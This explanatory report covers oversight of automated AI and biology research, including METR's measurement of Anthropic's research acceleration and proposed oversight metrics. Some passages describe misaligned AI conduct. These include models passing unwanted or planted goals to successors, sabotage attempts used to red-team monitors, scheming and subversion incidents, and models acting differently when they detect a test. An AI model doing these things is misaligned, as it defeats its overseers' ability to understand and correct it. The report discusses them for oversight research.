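# Oversight of automated research in AI and biotechnology

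## What automated research is and who oversees it

Automated research is scientific or engineering work in which AI systems carry out steps that people used to do, such as proposing an experiment, writing the code or laboratory protocol, running it, and interpreting the result. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion" because it could design even better machines. A less dramatic version of this now happens every day inside AI companies, and a related process is under way in biology laboratories. In both fields the work runs as a research pipeline, a repeated cycle of proposing, running and analysing experiments in which each round feeds the next.

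### One cycle of AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. It ranges from an engineer letting a model finish a function to a laboratory with no people in it. The fullest public account of the subject is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report divides the work between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and assemble data. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power.

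Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long programming tasks. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, writes the code for a small test. It starts the training run, watches for crashes and fixes what breaks. A second model grades the outputs, which people used to do. The agent then tabulates the scores and suggests what to try next. If the new mix helps, the team uses it in the next large training run. The company then gives its own staff access to the resulting model (internal deployment), often before releasing it to the public. That model writes the code for the next round of tests slightly better than its predecessor did.

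In mid-2025, agents mostly did the engineering part of this work. One company employee at the CSET workshop described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could build. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. The primer reports that in some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

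In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the most automated form of AI research, AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement, and each generation helps to build the next. Definitions of RSI differ, which affects what a rule based on the term would cover. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reserves the term for a system that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without any human involvement. Under that definition, a company could avoid RSI by having one employee click "approve". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a looser definition that covers any system that improves its own training or code and then uses the improved version to improve further. By that definition, the institute sees RSI already emerging inside frontier developers,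 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

How far the loop will run is a matter of real dispute. Toner and colleagues set out four pictures of it:

- In the "explosion" version, AI takes over a growing share of the work, the boost to productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and each bottleneck gives way soon after it appears.
- In the "fizzle" version, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each further gain in capability costs so much more effort that progress levels off anyway.
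- In the third picture, some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else. This is Amdahl's law, borrowed from computer science. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Agents that did 80% of the work instantly would speed up the whole only fivefold, because people would still need the same time for the other 20%.
- In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps turning up new kinds of work that only people can do, so they stay central.

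Evidence may not settle in time whether progress will be fast or slow. Toner and colleagues observe that people who expect fast progress can blame any shortfall on poor software tools that someone will soon fix, while people who expect slow progress can explain any success by saying that the easy tasks were automated first.

### One cycle of automated biology

The biological cycle usually starts with a biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genes or genomes. Lu and Lewis give two open-source examples in *Governance strategies for biological AI*. ESM3 predicts the structure and function of proteins and designs new ones. Evo 2 can design whole genomes as large as a bacterium's.

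Say a company wants an enzyme that keeps working in very hot water. The design tool proposes a few hundred sequences. The company sends them to a DNA supplier, which makes the molecules and ships them. Robots put the DNA into cells, grow the cells and measure how well each version of the enzyme withstands the heat. The measurements go back to the design tool as new data, and it proposes a better batch. Lu and Lewis call this the design–make–test–analyse cycle and describe AI taking part at every stage, including directing real experiments with very little human oversight.

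Two kinds of laboratory make the testing step fast. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. Many laboratories are both, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses the names interchangeably. The distinction matters for oversight because it is unclear who chose the experiment in a self-driving laboratory and who the customer is in a cloud laboratory.

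### Why the two loops behave differently

Each cycle of automated AI research gives the company a better researcher for the next cycle, whereas a cycle of automated biology research gives it a better enzyme, which can't design the next one. The design tool does learn from the experimental data, but only narrowly. Larger gains in speed come from outside the biology cycle, through improvements in the general-purpose models that read the literature, frame the question, plan the experiment and write the software that runs the robots. Faster progress inside AI companies would therefore speed up biology too, after some delay.

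The delay could be long. Toner and colleagues point out that in many fields even the best experts can't find an answer by reasoning alone. They have to try something, look at the result and try again, and experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow. Automated laboratories ease this constraint but don't remove it.

The most useful difference for oversight is that the biology loop requires someone to make physical DNA, while a company can run the whole AI loop on its own computers, where outsiders have no routine opportunity to inspect it. The Congressional Research Service stresses that someone must synthesise and test an AI-generated sequence before anyone knows whether it works or whether it is dangerous.

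### Who oversees AI research

Congress has passed no law that gives any US agency broad authority over AI development. A handful of bodies have varying degrees of access to what happens inside AI companies, and most of them need the companies' permission.

Safety teams inside the companies see more of the research than any other overseer. They test models for dangerous abilities and write the frameworks that set out how the company will respond to them. OpenAI's framework of May 2026, for example, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A safety team can recommend holding a model back, but the decision is made by executives, who also set the team's budget and face competition from other laboratories. Outside pressure on this arrangement has so far been mild. In September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,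 Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Outside evaluators are another source of oversight. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete and has assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Such evaluators can publish their findings, and a bad report can embarrass a company, but they depend on the company for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves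 or buy from assessors they choose.

AISI is technically the strongest of the state bodies. It is a directorate of the UK's science ministry, and AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the government set it up to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that it has tested frontier systems since November 2023. It also develops and tests safeguards. It works with developers by agreement, as in its research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and does not license models. Its influence comes from having knowledge that ministers and companies want.

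Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). US documents may therefore use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while elsewhere "superintelligence" means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

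CAISSI works on how to measure AI models. With the company Scale AI, it produced a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test and found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre also drafts guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much an AI model adds to what a user could already do, is open for public comment for 90 days. Neither the test nor the guidance obliges a developer to do anything. The White House completed a framework for government evaluation of advanced models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and officials did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date at the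 time (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). A few new laws require developers to report some information, but at the time of the CSET report, none of them focused on how much of the research AI was doing.

### Who oversees automated biology

Biology has older oversight bodies than AI, and several of them can refuse to allow research. Even so, the US system is a patchwork of federal law, guidance and self-governance, and the parts that apply depend on the experiment and the organism.

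Research funders can restrict research by withholding money. In June 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended funding for research that engineers new capabilities into pathogens. A White House policy of July 2026 goes further in restricting dangerous gain-of-function research, the US term for work that makes a biological agent more harmful in defined ways. The policy applies when a laboratory plans to create or modify such an agent based on a computer-generated design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building design tools, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country on a restricted list.

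Universities, hospitals and companies have institutional biosafety committees. An institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have one, with at least two members from outside the institution. The committee reads the protocol and can demand changes or refuse approval, and the riskier categories of experiment may not start until it approves them. It reviews projects that a named scientist has written down in advance, so the process is poorly suited to a laboratory where software chooses experiments the night before they run.

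The law requires laboratories to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before possessing any pathogen or toxin on its list, and violations carry penalties. The Congressional Research Service notes that no overarching federal biosafety law carries enforceable penalties beyond this programme. Because the list covers known agents, it is poorly suited to overseeing tools designed to produce new sequences.

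DNA suppliers are private firms that handle the one step nearly every design has to pass through. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, follow a common protocol for checking both the sequence and the customer, a practice known as synthesis screening. A national policy of 5 November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that do this screening. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of the design tools. Together with the exemption in the July policy, this concentrates US biological oversight on the physical half of the cycle and leaves very little oversight of the half that AI is changing fastest.

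### What oversight takes for granted

Ginns and colleagues argue that regulators of dangerous or fragile industries, from nuclear plants to airlines and banks, have always relied on three things: people can understand the work, it moves at a speed they can keep up with, and someone answers for it. For example, members of a biosafety committee can read the protocol and meet before the experiment starts, and a named scientist is responsible if it goes wrong.

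Ginns and colleagues think RSI undermines all three assumptions. The case is strongest for the first two. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce, and they expect heavier automation to leave fewer records that a person can read and less time to read them. The third assumption looks stronger, because a company remains liable for code that an agent wrote, but the decision behind that code becomes harder to trace. If agents proposed a change, tested it and merged it along with four hundred others that week, there may be no person who chose it and no meeting where anyone could have objected.

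### Two routes to greater risk

Automation can make AI more dangerous in two ways, which Toner and colleagues take from earlier work and which their workshop endorsed.

One concern is speed, because faster research brings dangerous capabilities sooner, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leaves everyone else less time to notice and respond. AISI warns that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. In biology, a small change can be enough to make a useful tool harmful. Lu and Lewis cite a drug-discovery model that normally penalised toxic molecules. When its developers changed the setting to reward toxicity, it generated more than 40,000 toxic candidates. These were computer predictions, and turning any of them into a weapon would have required chemistry that the model could not do. Faster research also brings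 new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases sooner, which is why Lu and Lewis object to policy based only on the dangers.

The other is that, as agents do more of the work, fewer people see how a model was developed. Inside the company, staff find it harder to spot and prevent harm. Several workshop participants worried that a model with unwanted goals, acquired by accident in training or planted by an attacker, could use the automated pipeline to pass those goals on to its successors. Outside the company, the gap between the best internal model and the best public one may widen, leaving regulators and independent researchers to study outdated systems. In the worst case Toner and colleagues describe, AI development accelerates enormously in secret, and the rest of the world learns of it when the resulting systems start to act.

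Oversight can fail because people cannot see what a laboratory is doing or because the work moves too fast for them to follow, and these problems call for different remedies. Slowing down a laboratory that nobody can see into would not make it safe. Even with perfect records, a fast laboratory may produce work more quickly than people can review it. Competition pushes companies toward both problems, since removing a human check also saves the time it took.

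Participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme outcomes are, but they broadly agreed that such outcomes are possible and that preparation should start now. They also disagreed about what would follow if AI research became fully automated. Some thought a system able to do AI research would be good at nearly everything else. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or long trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in medicine, manufacturing or biology. If the second group is right, there will be a delay between the automation of an AI company and its effects outside the company, and governments could use that time to act if someone tells them the automation has begun.

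## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Someone has to measure the automation of AI research before anyone can tell a government that it has begun, but people measure it in different ways. Some count how much of the work AI does, such as its share of the code. Some estimate how much faster researchers work. Others measure how much faster the models themselves improve, which matters most to an overseer because it determines how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. The results can differ widely, so a claim of "2x" or "8x" means little unless the reader knows what was measured. In October 2026, some Anthropic staff put the boost from AI as high as 12 times, while the company's models were improving at about twice their old pace, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

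METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the speed-up from inside a company. Its main result is an acceleration factor.

### Computing an acceleration factor

An acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. Measuring these rates requires a scale on which scores can keep rising as models improve. No single benchmark is enough, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't score much higher. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released.

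The measurer then plots each model's score against its date, picks the date when the trend seems to bend, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph for Anthropic in several ways and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR's ratio of the two slopes is 1.9, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year.

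Dividing slopes only works if progress follows a straight line on the chosen scale. METR also tracks time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, which grow exponentially. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts their recent growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024. The speed-up is the ratio of the slopes on a log scale, log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, which means the doubling time has roughly halved. Dividing 10 by 3 would overstate the speed-up as 3.3.

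Estimates can change depending on judgement calls such as which models to include and which reference period to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An unusually slow reference period makes later progress look fast by comparison.

The hardest thing to determine is whether the trend has become steeper or scores have jumped once. A much larger model can raise scores without changing the pace of progress afterwards, and Anthropic introduced a family of such models, Mythos, during this period. METR's analysis rules out a jump as the whole explanation, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data points well. The difference matters for planning because next year's progress depends on the slope, and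 the jump may not happen again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic could decline requests and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

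METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The factor of 1.9 from the AECI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects the scatter of the points around the lines under one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

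Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons between them misleading. METR also warns that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, and that it is uncertain how well scores on tidy tasks reflect ability on messier real-world ones.

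METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Its agreement with METR let it redact any non-public information, and it explained that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence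 had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend but not the reasons for thinking AI caused it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This wording left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

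METR also disclosed some weaknesses in its own position. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

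### From faster models to faster researchers

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR calls the guess very uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other, and other causes probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

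Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so the growth rates of the two add together. Call them *c* and *s*. To double the total, *s* + *c*, while compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to rise from *s* to 2*s* + *c*. That is 2 + *c*/*s* times the old rate. If compute and software used to contribute equally, software progress must triple. If compute contributed half as much as software, it must go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
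2. Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, because they need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. At a faster pace, the easy ideas run out sooner. Keeping up a doubled pace takes more and more labour, so today's figure should be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

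On this account, AI helps Anthropic as much as giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day would. This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but the agreement shouldn't count for much, although Cotra finds it striking. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had put little thought into their answers, and Cotra's figure assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before.

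Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train final models, but experiment compute is a separate budget. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling experiment compute would speed it up by 37% even if researchers worked no faster. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

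Part of this dispute is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying, then AI caused the whole gain if the effect of that compute is credited to AI, and half of it otherwise. An overseer cares less about credit than about what would slow the process down, and on Tadepalli's figures, limiting research compute would slow it considerably.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

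Companies mostly publish measures of activity, and these figures are more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

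There are several reasons to expect a gap. Some of the code is worse than it looks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that wasn't worth writing before, such as a dashboard for three people. Finally, writing code is only part of research. By Amdahl's law, if coding took a third of researchers' time and they now do it eight times faster, their research as a whole goes only about 1.4 times faster.

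That last calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, when in practice they can shift toward tasks that coding agents make easier. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than double what individual researchers get done. Even so, the limits on compute and ideas that Cotra describes still constrain how much this gain speeds up overall progress.

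AI's share of research work is a slightly better measure than the volume of code it writes. By Anthropic's own count, AI leads 26% of the company's research work, up from 1% five months earlier. That steep rise is an important warning, but the share is a weak measure of speed. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the total would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share also depends on how the company divides work into tasks and on what "leads" means. OpenAI counts agent workdays per researcher, which measures effort rather than results. An agent that spends a week on a dead end adds as many workdays as one that spends a week finding something useful.

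Anthropic also reports results on fixed tasks. Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. On a recurring test that asks a model to make training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These are real gains in ability, but tests with a clear score are the kind of work AI does best. Nobody has audited the figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

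Choosing which experiments to run is a central part of research that people still mostly do themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. In some cases they beat human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is only part of deciding what to work on, but the result weakens the argument that human judgement about experiments will always be a bottleneck.

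Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work depend heavily on the question asked. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be just as happy if it lost all AI assistance and its technical employees instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Few survey respondents have that definition in mind. They may be remembering one task that went very well, or one they would never have attempted without AI. wunan, a forum commenter, doubted an Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3, because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026), METR criticised another of the company's surveys for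 its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Counting discoveries does not rely on anyone's opinion. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, looked for a change in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But a count can also rise because more people are looking or because they report smaller finds, and public records miss AI companies' most valuable algorithms, which the companies keep secret. METR has also separated human from agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can see who found what in the contest, but it is a tiny fraction of the scale of a frontier developer's work.

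### Evidence for a smaller or narrower speed-up

Epoch AI's trend for the whole industry raises a doubt about whether AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discussed after METR's assessment came out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The best score of any developer's models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and has kept roughly that pace since. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's own trend sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. If reasoning models had sped up the frontier once and AI research automation had sped it up again, it should now be moving four times as fast as it was before 2024, but it isn't. Anthropic may instead have sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

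An industry's total revenue can also grow at a faster rate when no company's growth has sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

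The late-arrival theory fits METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers and its view that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025. But METR claims that AI now sustains the faster pace, whatever started it, and most of the evidence for that is redacted. Future scores will help to distinguish between the explanations. If the cause was a one-off change in training methods, Anthropic's line should stay straight or flatten, while a growing contribution from AI could make it steeper. By Cotra's argument, though, a straight line could also reflect a growing contribution from AI, because just holding a doubled pace takes more and more help from AI.

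Anthropic's models are likely improving on well-specified tasks faster than they did before October 2025, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3. AI has probably caused a substantial part of this speedup, but estimates of its share range from under half to about 80%, and the strongest evidence for the higher figure is secret. The evidence that AI has sped up the whole industry is much weaker. None of the measurements suggests that AI is already developing its own successors without people, and they are too imprecise to support a rule that depends on whether the factor is 1.9 or 2.1.

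### Measuring oversight as well as speed

An acceleration factor doesn't measure whether people still understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that also cover this kind of oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide oversight, which depends on expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools. A company with plenty of capacity can still leave a gap, because checking the work takes time and money.

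| Metric | What the measurer records | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas | Potential for automation; safety against capabilities work |
| 2. Controlled comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams | Potential for automation; whether people still add value |
| 3. Red-teaming of oversight | Share of sabotage attempts caught, using AI told to attempt them | Oversight capacity |
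| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency to scheme, sabotage or cheat | Need for oversight |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Pace of progress |
| 6. Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and productivity, by type of work | Extent of automation; differences between teams |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices about research agendas, training and deployment | Need for oversight, and how much takes place |
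| 8. Researchers' time | Hours on each activity, from tracking software | Extent of automation; time spent on oversight |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-made outputs with defects, by level of checking | The oversight gap |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI's attempts to undermine real research | Need for oversight |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Extent of automation; oversight capacity |
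| 12. Compute use | Division of compute among research activities | Extent of automation |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Extent of automation |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take with and without human approval | Extent of automation; need for oversight |

The spending and staffing metrics are among the easiest to collect, but they are also easy to misread. As AI takes over research, money should move from salaries to compute, and compute from training models to running them internally. But a company that doubles its training budget also raises capital's share of its spending without automating anything, and headcount can fall because of a bad year rather than automation. Time tracking measures daily work more directly and could show, for instance, that researchers spend their mornings reviewing what agents did overnight, but it raises privacy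 concerns.

A red-teaming exercise may show that a company's monitors catch 90% of sabotage by a model instructed to attempt it, but not how often a model would attempt sabotage without instructions. In misalignment tests, frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so the results may make them look better aligned than they are.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while a larger share of its work has defects, that is much more worrying than either change alone. Comparing safety teams with other teams also matters. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, so a company could double its overall research speed while its safeguards fall behind.

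For a company starting from nothing, Chan and colleagues suggest beginning with the records of high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and AI permissions. They also suggest that governments develop ways to receive the sensitive figures in confidence. The retrospectives take the most work, because the company has to tag each AI-made output, note how closely anyone checked it, and look for defects later. They are also the only metric on the list that directly tracks the oversight gap.

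## Measuring how much AI speeds up biology

A single number for how much AI speeds up biology would be hard to compute, because a new enzyme, a new genome and a new drug can't be measured on a common scale. A more useful approach is to follow a project from start to finish and measure how much time AI saves at each stage. The stages are coming up with an idea, designing a molecule, ordering the DNA, running experiments, analysing the data, scaling up production and, for a medicine, testing it on people. So far AI has helped most with the stages that need only a computer.

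### Ideas, designs and data

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an immunology team reports giving its experimental data to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which within minutes offered insights the team had missed despite knowing the field well. The model also correctly predicted that briefly exposing engineered immune cells to a certain compound would make them better at killing cancer cells. This is a success story, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model's ideas fail.

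Benchmarks cover a wider range of work, but their questions are tidier than real research. On a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, argues that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions of fact, whereas real work is often ambiguous. For this benchmark, experts wrote 750 tasks that are more realistic. Tests of data analysis have the same problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, because existing tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday results include failed experiments and blurry pictures.

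AI models are already very good at designing proteins, but genomes are harder. McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that a protein is a single self-contained chain, while even the simplest genome contains several genes. When the Arc Institute first released Evo 2, its designs for small bacterial genomes and a yeast chromosome existed only on a computer.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They had nearly 300 of the designs made and got 16 working viruses, according to the chemical-information service CAS. A mixture of these viruses killed strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to the natural virus the designs were based on, but a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not.

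About 18 of every 19 designs failed, and the researchers had to build them to find out which. CAS concludes that the main obstacle is now making and testing designs, because the number that must be built rises much faster than the cost of computing as genomes get longer. Better design tools may therefore increase the demand for synthetic DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can run parts of the design work themselves, which lets experts try far more designs than before, including dangerous ones.

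### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented attempt to speed up the experiments themselves is a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost per gram of making a fluorescent protein that biologists often use as a benchmark. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which mixes DNA and other ingredients with the protein-making machinery from broken-open bacteria. This method is unusually well suited to fast repetition because the reaction contains no living cells, so there is no wait for cells to grow during each test.

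In each round, GPT-5 designed plates holding dozens of mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots then combined the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly each mixture glowed. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next round.

The team ran six rounds in six months, and the last three took two months. Those rounds tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The project as a whole tested about 36,000 on more than 580 plates, which are the figures used in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

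People did a good deal of the work:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots. They also prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines.
- In the first round, copies of the same mixture sometimes gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several stock solutions, which brought the typical variation down to 17%.
- GPT-5 kept asking for ingredients that weren't on its list. Staff had it rank its requests and bought the ones that were on sale.
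- Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper containing the rival recipe.

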